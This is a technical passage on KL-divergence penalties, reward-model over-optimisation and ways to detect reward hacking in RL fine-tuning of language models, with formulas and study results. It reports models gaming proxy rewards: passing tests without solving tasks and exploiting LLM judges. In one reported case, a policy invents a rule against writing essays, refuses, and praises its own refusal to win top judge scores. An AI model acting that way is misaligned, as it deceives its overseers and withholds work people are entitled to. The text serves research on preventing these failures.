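The update rule caps the measured divergence's percentage error from the target at 20% in either direction, so the weight $\beta$ changes by at most 2% per update. If the target is 6 nats and the measured divergence is 6.6, the weight rises by 1%. If the divergence is 9, the weight rises by 2%, and about 35 such updates would double it.

Ziegler and colleagues set target KL divergences of 6 nats for descriptive text and 10 for cheerful text. A divergence of 10 nats means that the trained model is typically about 22,000 times as likely as the original model to produce the continuations it writes. Raters preferred the trained model's continuations to the original's 86% of the time for descriptive text and 88% for cheerful text. For two summarising tasks, they used fixed penalty weights of 0.1 and 0.03 instead of targets.

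In a fixed problem, a weight and a budget are two ways of specifying the same policy. In the four-action example, a budget of 0.16 nats gives the same policy as a weight of 2. They give different policies when the reward is not what the engineer expected. Suppose D's proxy reward is 20 instead of 10. With the weight fixed at 2, the agent picks D 48% of the time, and its true return is about −23. With the budget fixed at 0.16 nats, it picks D only 2.4% of the time, and its true return is 0.57, which is still worse than the demonstrator's.

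A budget has its own danger, because the controller treats too little departure as an error as well. If the agent has already made the useful improvements, the controller keeps lowering the weight until the agent finds something else to change. In the original example, a target of 2 nats would push $\beta$ just below 1 and the true return below −9. (Whether the budget should cover a whole episode or each step is a further choice, with large consequences for long tasks.)

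An adaptive weight can also hurt training. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), a run with an adaptive weight began to lose reward partway through. The model had moved so far from its starting point that the penalty dominated the reward. Lambert reports that developers have since mostly returned to a small fixed weight, or to none. TRL, an open-source training library, has deleted its adaptive controller. Another library, open-instruct, uses a fixed weight of 0.05.

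### Finding a workable weight

The training reward is a poor guide to the right weight, because the formula implies that the proxy return of the best policy never falls as $\beta$ gets smaller. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) encountered this problem when rewarding a model for answering rewordings of a question consistently, since a model can score well by giving the same useless answer every time. For tasks without known correct answers, the paper recommends starting from a weight of 0.05 and choosing the final value by accuracy on a small held-out set, as judged by another language model. The judge's score is also a proxy, but the agent was not trained to maximise it.

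In practice, a KL penalty can raise even the measured reward, because training with a weak penalty can fail before it reaches the best policy. *SuperHF* (2023) compared ten weights from 0 to 0.4 for a chatbot. The average score was −2.86 with no penalty, peaked at −1.85 with a weight of 0.2, and fell to −2.13 at 0.4. The paper attributes the low scores at small weights to unstable training. A sweep that includes only very small weights would miss this improvement.

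Trying many weights is expensive if each needs its own training run. The closed-form solution offers a shortcut, which *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses to adjust the weight for each training example. If $\pi_\beta$ is the best policy for one weight, the best policy for another weight $\beta'$ is

$$\pi_{\beta'}(a) \;\propto\; \rho(a)\left(\frac{\pi_\beta(a)}{\rho(a)}\right)^{\beta/\beta'}.$$

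In the four-action example, the policy for $\beta = 4$ picks D about 8.1 times as often as the demonstrator does. Halving the weight squares that ratio to 65, and rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 gives D a probability of 0.6%, which matches the table. An engineer can use this calculation to preview the policy at a smaller weight and look for behaviour that would become common. The preview is reliable only to the extent that training reached the best policy for the first weight.

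### Protecting behaviour on other text

A KL penalty compares the model with its reference only on the prompts used in reinforcement learning, so the model can still change on other prompts. OpenAI had this problem with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). OpenAI trained the reference model to imitate demonstrations written by hired labellers, and trained the reward model on their rankings of answers. After reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the model did worse on several public language benchmarks.

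The remedy was to keep training on ordinary text as well. Leaving out the notation for prompts, the full objective was

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(y) - \beta\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)}\right] \;+\; \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{pretraining text}}\left[\ln\pi(x)\right].$$

The last term is behaviour cloning on text like the model's pretraining data, so it rewards the model for predicting text unrelated to the customers' requests. Setting $\gamma = 27.8$ worked across model sizes. Raising the KL weight $\beta$ to 2, a hundred times its usual value, did not recover the lost performance.

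As in the robot experiments of Tharwat and colleagues, the penalty did little to protect behaviour in situations it did not cover. An engineer who wants to protect a behaviour should include situations that call for it in the training data, since a larger weight on situations that don't is a poor substitute. The pretraining term made little difference to how often labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers, so the protection did little harm to performance on the main task.

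### Training with no penalty

Most systems that learn from human preferences still use a KL penalty, according to Lambert's book chapter *Regularization*. Developers of reasoning models and of agents that use software tools have largely abandoned it. They often use verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether a mathematical answer is right or code passes its tests. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* traces the change in work using GRPO, an algorithm that scores each answer against others to the same question. The usual weight fell from 0.04 to 0.001, and several later projects removed the penalty. The reasoning is that a rule-based check has no learned reward model for the agent to exploit.

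Two Chinese models from 2026, GLM-5 and Kimi K3, follow this approach. Lambert quotes GLM-5's developers as saying they removed the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement", and says that Kimi K3's recipe has no reference policy. He also describes a test from his own work on agents that work by typing commands into a terminal. A small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, so the final recipe set the penalty's weight to zero.

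*Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses that recipe. It raised the success rate of a small open model, Qwen 3.5 9B, from 20.5% to 29.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of difficult terminal tasks. The project also gives a reason to be cautious about verifiable rewards. A language model reviewed the automatically generated training tasks and judged that 76% had tests too weak to enforce a correct solution and that 11% leaked the answer. Ivison and colleagues had the faulty tests rewritten where possible and dropped the rest. An engineer who trains without a KL penalty and skips such a review may be using a reward that is easy to cheat.

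Some projects still need a small penalty. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that training easily collapsed without one, and that a weight of 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that 0.0001 worked better than 0.001 on mathematics.

Such a small weight has almost no effect on which policy is best. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, then with a weight of 0.0001 the optimal policy's odds of answering correctly are $e^{10{,}000}$ times the reference policy's. The benefit must therefore come from how the penalty affects the course of training, possibly because GRPO learns nothing from the rewards when every sampled answer to a question gets the same score, which leaves only the penalty to determine the update for that question. A weight this small can help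 keep training stable, but it is no reason to worry less about reward hacking.

Many developers now limit a different kind of drift, between the model that generates the attempts and the model being updated. In large systems, these run on separate sets of computers, so the attempts may come from a slightly older version. Even with identical parameters, the two sets can compute slightly different probabilities. Training on mismatched data can make the model collapse, and Lambert reports that in the terminal project the instability grew when a task took more than ten turns. *GLM-5* (2026) ignores any token whose probability differs by more than a factor of two between the two sets. Ivison and colleagues use a similar filter.

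These filters compare the model with a recent version of itself, so they do not keep it close to the original reference. Suppose each update can raise an action's probability by at most 10% of its current value. An action that starts at one in 10,000 can still become near-certain after 97 updates, even though each update is small.

GLM-5's developers do bring back earlier models at the end of training. They found that training on one objective after another gradually eroded skills learned earlier. In a final stage, the model writes answers and receives, for each token, the difference

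$$\ln \pi_{\text{teacher}} - \ln \pi_{\text{model}},$$

where the teacher is a saved copy from an earlier stage. Averaged over the model's own answers, this signal is minus the KL divergence from the teacher. It is the usual imitation penalty, applied without any task reward and only after the agent has had its freedom.

### Why the model stays near its starting point anyway

Most models stay fairly close to where they began even when the KL weight is zero. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared behaviour cloning with reinforcement learning that had no KL penalty. They trained a three-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot model to pick up a can. Stronger models produced the language model's cloning data for mathematics and science. Reinforcement learning used only a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

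They then tested skills that the training had not covered, such as general knowledge and programming for the language model and opening drawers for the robot. To make the comparison fair, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared those that did equally well on the new task. Reinforcement learning left the old skills almost unchanged, while cloning damaged them, most of all after training on mathematics. In a separate test of cloning on the science questions, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters showed the same trade-off as the smaller model.

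The KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting for a small image classifier in a toy experiment, and 71% for the language models. Lambert quotes only the higher figure. Other measures, such as the size of the change in the network's parameters, predicted forgetting less well.

The toy experiment also shows that cloning does not have to cause forgetting. The classifier had to name any even digit when shown an even digit, and any odd digit when shown an odd one, so each image had several correct answers. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct answers were closest to what the network already tended to output, and cloned those. The resulting network forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. Someone collecting demonstrations for an existing model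 can therefore reduce forgetting by choosing good examples that resemble what the model already does.

Reinforcement learning stays close to the starting model because it trains on the model's own attempts. It can only raise the probability of answers the model has already produced, whereas cloning can train the model on answers it would almost never have given. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing four training methods on the science questions. Two trained on the model's own answers and two on answers from elsewhere, and one method in each pair also learned from wrong answers. The two that used the model's own answers reached the same accuracy as the others with a much smaller KL divergence. Learning from wrong answers made little difference.

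With a success-or-failure reward, the tendency has an exact form. Suppose a model samples answers and keeps only the successful ones. The kept answers follow

$$q(y) = \frac{\rho(y)}{\rho(\text{success})} \quad\text{for successful } y,$$

and zero otherwise. Of all policies that always succeed, this one has the smallest $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\rho)$. It is also the limit of the penalised solution $\pi^*$ as $\beta$ shrinks to zero. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning which repeatedly reweights its own samples converges to the closest fully successful policy it can represent, even with no penalty in the objective. The proof needs conditions on the set of possible policies that neural networks do not generally meet, so for real models it explains a tendency and does not guarantee the result.

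### When the nearest successful policy is an exploit

Of the policies that earn full reward, the one closest to the original model can still be harmful. Suppose a coding model solves a difficult task properly in one attempt out of 1,000, and in one out of 100 finds a way to pass the tests without solving it. If both kinds of attempt earn full reward, the closest policy that always passes keeps the original ratio of one proper solution to ten cheats, so cheating rises from 1% of attempts to 91%.

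The ratio can also help the designer. If the reward in the four-action example were 1 for B and D and 0 for the rest, the nearest successful policy would pick D only once in about 3,000 decisions. But the proxy in the example gives D a much higher score than B, so an agent trained without a penalty is rewarded for shifting further towards D for as long as training lasts.

This shift happens later if the exploit is rare, but it is still likely in a long run. Ivison and colleagues trained their terminal agents with 32 attempts at each of 8 tasks per step, which comes to at least 128,000 attempts over 500 steps. An exploit that appeared in one of every 10,000 attempts would turn up about 13 times even if training never made it more common, and training would start to do so after the first few successes.

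Closeness to the reference is also better evidence of the form of a model's behaviour than of its purpose. While working on their cheerful-text model, Ziegler and colleagues introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. The reversed reward alone would normally have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the model kept writing fluent, natural language. Raters were told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write nothing else, whatever the opening passage. The researchers were asleep during the training run and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

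## Recognising when a proxy reward has been over-optimised

Over-optimisation is usually harder to notice than the sign error in the cheerful-text experiment, which was obvious as soon as someone read the output. The proxy reward keeps rising and the output still looks reasonable even after the true reward has peaked and started to fall. Engineers use a proxy because they can't measure the true reward, so they can't see this peak directly.

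### A large reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, got around this problem by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They treated this "gold" model's scores as the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller proxy models. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

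They optimised in two ways, by ordinary reinforcement learning and by best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-$n$ sampling has a known KL divergence from the original model, $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 5.9 nats for 1,000 answers.

With both methods, the gold reward rose, peaked and fell as the KL divergence grew. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold reward closely followed

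$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d).$$

The constant $a$ reflects how much true reward early optimisation brings, and $b$ reflects how quickly the proxy becomes misleading; both values differ between the two methods. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to zero at four times the KL divergence of its peak. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

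Larger proxy models had a smaller $b$, so optimisation against them was safer. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were little better than chance. A larger language model's gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller model's, so the larger model did not over-optimise sooner.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, with no separate reward model. The tests used GPT-4's judgements in place of the true reward. Correcting for answer length, which models often exploit, did not remove the decline.

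Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments without a KL penalty. When they added one, training settled at a smaller KL divergence, but the gold reward at any given divergence was unchanged, so the penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping the run early. The penalty also raised the proxy reward at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the two scores. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

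They also warn against using KL divergence to compare methods. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to achieve the same gain. KL divergence can also grow as a policy drifts in ways unrelated to the reward, and a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter the policy's behaviour.

### Preference data and the KL budget

A proxy trained on more comparisons should tolerate more optimisation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much more. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, no policy can gain more than

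$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

over the reference policy, where $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers, and the highest of that many normal draws grows very slowly with their number.

The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the dataset's size, by only about 0.7 nats each time the data doubles. Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the predicted form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gain.

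Their tests used best-of-n sampling and a direct reweighting of the reference policy's answers, both of which use little KL divergence. The rule is less useful for setting a KL budget in reinforcement learning. In one of the 2026 experiments described below, the gold reward peaked at a KL divergence of about 100 nats, although the logarithm of the size of the study's largest preference dataset is less than 15.

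### Heavy-tailed errors

Whether a KL penalty can contain a proxy's errors depends partly on how common the very largest errors are. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is the error. A quantity $X$ is heavy-tailed if

$$e^{sx}\,\Pr(X > x) \to \infty \quad\text{as } x \to \infty, \text{ for every } s > 0.$$

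In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the value grows. Earthquake losses are a typical example. Normal and exponential distributions have light tails.

If the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the reference policy, some policy can earn arbitrarily high proxy reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. The proof constructs such a policy. Suppose the reference policy's average proxy reward is zero, and let $q$ be its probability of scoring above a high threshold $t$.

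1. Take a policy that acts like the reference, except that it scores above $t$ with probability $c/t$. Those scores add at least $(c/t)\times t = c$ to its average reward, and for large $t$ the rest of its behaviour still averages close to zero.
2. Its KL divergence from the reference is at most $(c/t)\ln\frac{c/t}{q}$, which is less than $(c/t)\ln(1/q)$ once $t$ is larger than $c$.
3. Because the tail is heavy, $q$ is larger than $e^{-st}$ for any chosen $s$ once $t$ is large enough. Then $\ln(1/q)$ is less than $st$, and the divergence is less than $cs$.
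4. We can choose $s$ as small as we like, so the divergence shrinks towards zero while the average reward stays near $c$ or above. Nothing in the argument limits $c$.

Suppose the reference policy scores above $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, and the aim is an average reward of 100. A policy can reach it by scoring above 1,000 once in every ten answers, with a KL divergence from the reference of 1.1 nats. It can also reach it by scoring above a million once in every 10,000 answers, with a divergence of only 0.002 nats. If the probability were $e^{-t}$, a light tail, the divergence would be about 100 nats in both cases.

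The policy that scores above a million is almost identical to the reference policy, so if its extreme scores come from errors, its true reward is hardly any better. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but a training run may well produce a different one. Kwa and colleagues add that an upper limit on the reward rules out this particular failure.

They also prove a reassuring result for light tails. If $V$ and $X$ are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and $V$ has no upper limit, then the best penalised policy's true reward grows without limit as the penalty weight falls to zero. When both are normal, Gao and colleagues' formula gives the share of any proxy gain that is real:

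$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(V)}{\operatorname{Var}(V)+\operatorname{Var}(X)}.$$

If the proxy's error varies as much as the true reward, the true reward rises half as much as the proxy, and it never starts to fall.

The gold reward started to fall in the experiments, so at least one of these assumptions must fail for real proxies, most likely independence. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping, so the proxy's error grows just as the true reward stalls.

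The four-action example shows how much it matters whether the proxy's error is independent of the true reward. Its rewards are all bounded, so there are no heavy tails. But the only error is an overestimate of 60 for D, the action with the worst true reward, so a small penalty weight still leads to a policy with very low true reward.

Kwa and colleagues examined two public reward models. On 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, the larger reward model's scores looked roughly normally distributed. Its scores on random strings of tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. The highest-scoring string they found got 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the chat model's probability of writing it was about $e^{-1340}$. A policy that wrote this string 1% of the time would raise its average score by 0.02, with a KL divergence of about 13 nats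 from the chat model.

So these models appear to have light tails, although 16,000 samples reveal little about events rarer than about one in 16,000. Kwa and colleagues doubt that the errors are independent of the true reward. They conclude that the KL penalty cannot fully explain why training on learned rewards has worked as well as it has.

### Three tests of the penalty weight

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses language models that score answers from 0 to 9 as the proxy reward. The researchers trained these judges to agree with a larger gold judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Every policy trained on a judge that scored without reasoning first eventually exploited that judge. Most reached the top score of 9 from their own judge while their gold score fell. With larger judges, the gold score peaked higher and declined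 later, but it still declined.

Liu and colleagues then added a KL penalty, using their largest judge of this kind (14 billion parameters). The policy exploited the judge at every penalty weight they tried: 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1.

One possible reason is their training algorithm, GRPO, which divides the differences between scores by the spread of scores within each group of answers. If the answers to a question typically differ by 0.1 points, GRPO scales that difference up to a full unit of reward, so a penalty weight of 0.1 is equivalent to only 0.01 on the judge's scale. As the policy's scores bunch together near 9, the penalty would weaken further.

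*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) compares the penalty with a method that limits only the unreliable updates. The algorithm, a variant of GRPO, makes an answer more likely if its reward is above its group's average and less likely if it is below, so an error in the reward matters most when it puts an answer on the wrong side of that average.

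Their method, SignCert-PO, estimates how easily that could happen. Let $A$ be the answer's reward minus the group average, and let $h$ measure how far the answer's internal features in the reward model are from the group's average features. The smallest change to the reward model's final layer that would flip the sign of $A$ is

$$\Delta = \frac{|A|}{h}, \qquad\text{and the method multiplies the update by}\qquad 1 - \frac{\epsilon}{\Delta}.$$

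Suppose $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $h = 2$. An answer with $A = 0.5$ has $\Delta = 0.25$, so its update keeps 60% of its strength. An answer with $A = 0.1$ has $\Delta = 0.05$, and its update changes direction.

The table gives the share of outputs that the gold model preferred to human-written ones.

| Training | Summaries, 1B model | Summaries, 3B model | Instructions, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 15.7% | 35.6% | 37.8% |
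| Reward training | 21.0% | 89.9% | 26.9% |
| Reward training with SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 91.2% | 48.6% |

On the instruction task, ordinary reward training made the model worse than the imitator it started from. The benefit of SignCert-PO varied, and it did not help with a 1.5B model on summaries. Ono and colleagues chose each method's settings by its gold score, which an engineer with only a proxy could not do.

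They also varied the KL weight for the smallest model. At 0.001, the gold reward collapsed with or without SignCert-PO. At 0.005 and 0.01, SignCert-PO achieved a higher gold reward than ordinary training at the same weight. At 0.01, the gold reward under ordinary training peaked at about 100 nats and then declined. Stopping at that peak would still have produced a worse policy than SignCert-PO's final one, which had also moved less far from the imitator.

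A stronger penalty can also reduce performance without any benefit. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a tiny network on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. For each problem, an automatic checker rewarded the correct answer and one wrong answer. In the relevant test, the checker accepted each wrong answer on only one problem.

Before reward training, the network answered correctly about 44% of the time, and roughly 13% of its accepted answers were wrong. Training without a penalty raised true accuracy to 97.8% and cut the share of accepted answers that were wrong to about 2.5%. With a penalty weight of 0.3, accuracy reached only 82.1% and that share stayed at 13%.

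The unpenalised network improved because all 64 problems share its parameters. Suppose the checker wrongly accepts 17 on one problem. It rejects 17 on the other 63, and each rejection makes the network less likely to write 17 on any problem. A KL penalty counteracts this effect, because the best penalised policy keeps the original proportions among answers with equal reward. A network that always passed the check but kept those proportions would have an accuracy of about 0.87, so the penalty must also have preserved some answers that the checker rejects.

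The effect reverses when the checker accepts the same wrong answer on every problem, because training then never discourages that answer. In one such setting, with a larger step size, the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose by 60 percentage points. A penalty strong enough to keep that share near 13% would have been well worth using.

### When a stronger penalty helps

A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference policy, but only indirectly affects which direction it moves in. It helps when exploits are much rarer under the reference policy than useful improvements, and when the penalty's weight is large enough to stop the policy before it reaches the exploits. In Ono and colleagues' experiment, a weight of 0.001 was too small to do this, even with SignCert-PO.

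If training passes through much the same policies with or without the penalty, a larger penalty weight only slows the decline or stops it earlier. Gao and colleagues saw this pattern, and Liu and colleagues consider their own result consistent with it. In that case, early stopping works just as well and does not require running a reference model during training. The penalty only does harm when the reference policy already cheats and training would have reduced the cheating.

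An engineer can find out which case applies by training with two or three weights and plotting an independent estimate of true reward against KL divergence.

| What the plot shows | Likely effect of the penalty | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The curves coincide, and runs with larger weights end sooner | It works like early stopping | Stop early, or keep a weight that ends near the peak |
| A larger weight gives a higher curve | It leads to better policies | Keep it and try a larger one |
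| A larger weight gives a lower curve, or ends while the curve is still rising | It prevents useful changes | Reduce it |

If the true reward falls at every practical weight, the reward itself needs repair. Li and colleagues compared two repairs to their checker that removed equally many errors. One removed a wrong answer that passed on every problem, and the other removed wrong answers that each passed on only one problem. Accuracy was 8 points higher with the first repair than with the second at one step size, and 38 points higher at a larger one. The reward during training was at least 0.973 in all cases, so it did not reveal the difference. Errors that many tasks share are therefore worth fixing before scattered ones.

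### Signs to watch during training

In practice, a held-out judge can stand in for a gold model. The judge can be a reward model, a language model or a group of people, as long as its scores are never used in training. The engineer saves a copy of the policy at regular intervals and has the judge score each copy on the same prompts. With 1,000 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so a one-point drop could easily be noise. If the judge's score falls over several successive copies while the proxy reward rises, the policy has probably been exploiting the proxy.

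Testing the proxy on the policy's latest outputs also helps. People compare pairs of new answers, and the engineer counts how often the proxy agrees with them. In Ono and colleagues' experiment, the proxy's accuracy fell towards 50%, the level of chance, as ordinary training moved the policy away from the imitator. With SignCert-PO, it stayed around 60%. About 200 comparisons are enough to distinguish these two levels. Agreement on old test data is a poor substitute because the policy no longer produces similar answers.

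The KL curve can give a rough forecast of the peak. Suppose the judge measures a gain of 1.0 at 4 nats and 1.5 at 25 nats. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning puts the peak at about 53 nats. If the second measurement were 1.6, the forecast would be 88 nats. Because small differences in measurement change the forecast this much, it can suggest when to start checking more often but not when to stop training.

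For early stopping, the engineer keeps the saved copy with the best held-out score and discards the later ones. A single low score may be noise, so it is safer to continue for a few more copies before deciding. When the judge's scores are used to choose among many copies, the final policy needs a fresh test with another judge. As an alternative to stopping, Gao and colleagues suggest collecting new comparisons of the policy's current answers, retraining the proxy and carrying on. Under simplifying assumptions, they calculate that the extra gain grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds of retraining.

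A held-out judge can also be fooled. When Liu and colleagues trained policies with judges that reasoned before scoring, the held-out gold judge's scores rose too, slowly at first and then steeply after 700 to 1,000 training steps. They found out why by reading the answers of one policy, based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Asked for an essay on personal habits, the policy refused, invented a rule against writing essays, and added a note praising its refusal. The gold judge gave this answer top marks. All of the more than 100 answers they inspected used the same trick, and rewording the judge's instructions to describe the trick did not help.

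The trick also worked on a public benchmark with a different judge, GPT-4.1, where the policy won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Both judges came from OpenAI, so a judge from another developer would have been a more independent check. A sudden jump in the held-out score is a reason to read the outputs before concluding that the policy has improved.

A person reading even one of those refusals would have spotted the problem. A random sample can easily miss rarer exploits. A policy like the one in the heavy-tail proof would be even harder to catch, because it exploits the proxy only once in thousands of answers and its KL divergence is close to zero. But a handful of answers would supply most of its total reward, so the engineer should read the highest-scoring answers as well as a random sample.

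## Choosing how distance from the demonstrator is measured

KL divergence hardly registers a policy that exploits its proxy very rarely. In the heavy-tail example, a policy that reached an extreme score once in 10,000 answers was only 0.002 nats from the reference policy. The chi-squared divergence between the same two policies is 10,000. For a policy $\pi$ and a reference policy $\rho$, it is

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_\rho) = \sum_{s,a}\frac{\bigl(\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_\rho(s,a)\bigr)^2}{\mu_\rho(s,a)}.$$

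Dividing by $\mu_\rho$ penalises rare behaviour heavily. In the four-action example, always taking action D has a chi-squared divergence of 9,999. If D were a hundred times rarer, the chi-squared divergence would be a hundred times larger, while the KL divergence would be only 50% larger.

### A penalty derived from the proxy's correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues work out how much a gain in proxy reward reveals about the true reward. They assume that the two rewards have a correlation of $r$ over the reference policy's behaviour, with standard deviations $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ for the proxy and $\sigma_R$ for the true reward. Writing $\Delta J$ for a policy's gain in return over the reference policy, they prove that

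$$\frac{\Delta J(R)}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta J(\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_\rho)}\right).$$

To prove this, we rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, then subtract $r$ times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder is the part of the proxy that is uncorrelated with the true reward, and its variance is $1-r^2$. A policy can raise the average of any quantity by at most that quantity's standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. So the remainder can account for at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$ of the proxy gain, and the rest is $r$ times the true gain.

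The table applies the bound to policies trained with a KL penalty in the four-action example, where $r$ is 0.85. The gains are in standard deviations of the true reward, and one standard deviation is about 1.15.

| KL weight | $\chi^2$ from demonstrator | Guaranteed true gain | Actual true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 1.5 | 5.3 | −0.37 | −0.35 |
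| 1 | 489 | −10.5 | −9.2 |

The bound is close to the true value here. It turns negative at a weight of about 1.7, which is also where the agent becomes worse than the demonstrator.

An engineer can also train on the bound directly. Dropping the constants leaves

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi,\tilde R) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_\rho)}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

A better proxy therefore needs a smaller penalty. In the example, $\lambda$ is 0.54, and the best policy picks B 99.8% of the time and D 0.2% of the time. Its true return is 2.88, compared with 1.81 for the best KL weight and 3 for always picking B. This penalty does better because an action's probability relative to the reference grows only linearly with its reward above a cut-off, whereas with a KL penalty it grows exponentially. D's much higher score therefore raises its probability far less.

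The example is also less sensitive to the weight $\lambda$. The agent still beats the demonstrator when $\lambda$ is as low as 0.08, but at 0.07 it picks D every time.

The correlation $r$ is hard to estimate because doing so requires true rewards for a sample of the reference policy's behaviour. A sample of 1,000 of the demonstrator's decisions usually contains no D. The measured correlation is then 1, so the formula gives a weight of zero. An engineer who doubts the estimate can use a larger weight, up to a ceiling of $\sigma_{\tilde R}$. This ceiling can be estimated without true rewards. In the example it is 1.03, and a weight of 1 raises the true return to 2.2. At or above the ceiling, departing from the demonstrator cannot increase the objective.

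The bound may also fail to certify a useful improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues construct problems in which some policy beats the reference on both rewards, yet no policy has a guaranteed gain above zero. An agent trained on the bound would then stay with the reference policy, which is safe, and miss the improvement.

### Similar actions, different situations

The bound uses occupancy measures, while most KL penalties compare action probabilities in each state. The difference matters when small changes accumulate. One of Laidlaw and colleagues' tests uses a simulated device that gives insulin to patients with type 1 diabetes. The true reward measures the risk to the patient's health, while the proxy prioritises the cost of insulin. An agent that tends to give slightly less insulin than the reference policy stays close to it in every state, but the patient's glucose gradually moves far outside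 the healthy range, into states that the reference policy rarely reaches.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a penalty on action probabilities cannot guarantee an improvement in true reward, whether it uses KL, chi-squared or any other divergence from the same broad family. Their proof uses an agent that can leave a good state but never return. Suppose the reference policy leaves 1% of the time at each step, and the new policy 2%. The KL divergence between their actions in the good state is only 0.004 nats, but with a discount factor of 0.99, the share of time spent in the bad state rises from about half to two-thirds.

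To penalise differences in occupancy, they train a classifier to distinguish the agent's states and actions from the reference policy's, much as GAIL does. They use its output to estimate $\mu_\pi/\mu_\rho$ and subtract a multiple of that estimate from the reward. This requires running the reference policy in the environment throughout training. The estimated ratio can also become very large in unfamiliar situations, so they cap the penalty to keep training stable, although this limits how strongly it can discourage the most unusual behaviour.

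The table shows the true return for three simulated tasks. In the pandemic task, the agent sets the level of lockdown and the proxy leaves out the political cost.

| Training | Insulin (thousands) | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −72.6 | −2.28 | −12.3 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −599.0 | −57.4 | −29.6 |
| KL penalty on actions | −73.4 | −1.33 | −12.2 |
| Chi-squared penalty on actions | −74.8 | −1.29 | −12.3 |
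| KL penalty on occupancy | −48.9 | −1.25 | −11.7 |
| Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | −47.6 | −1.15 | −11.2 |
| True reward | −43.4 | −0.93 | −2.7 |

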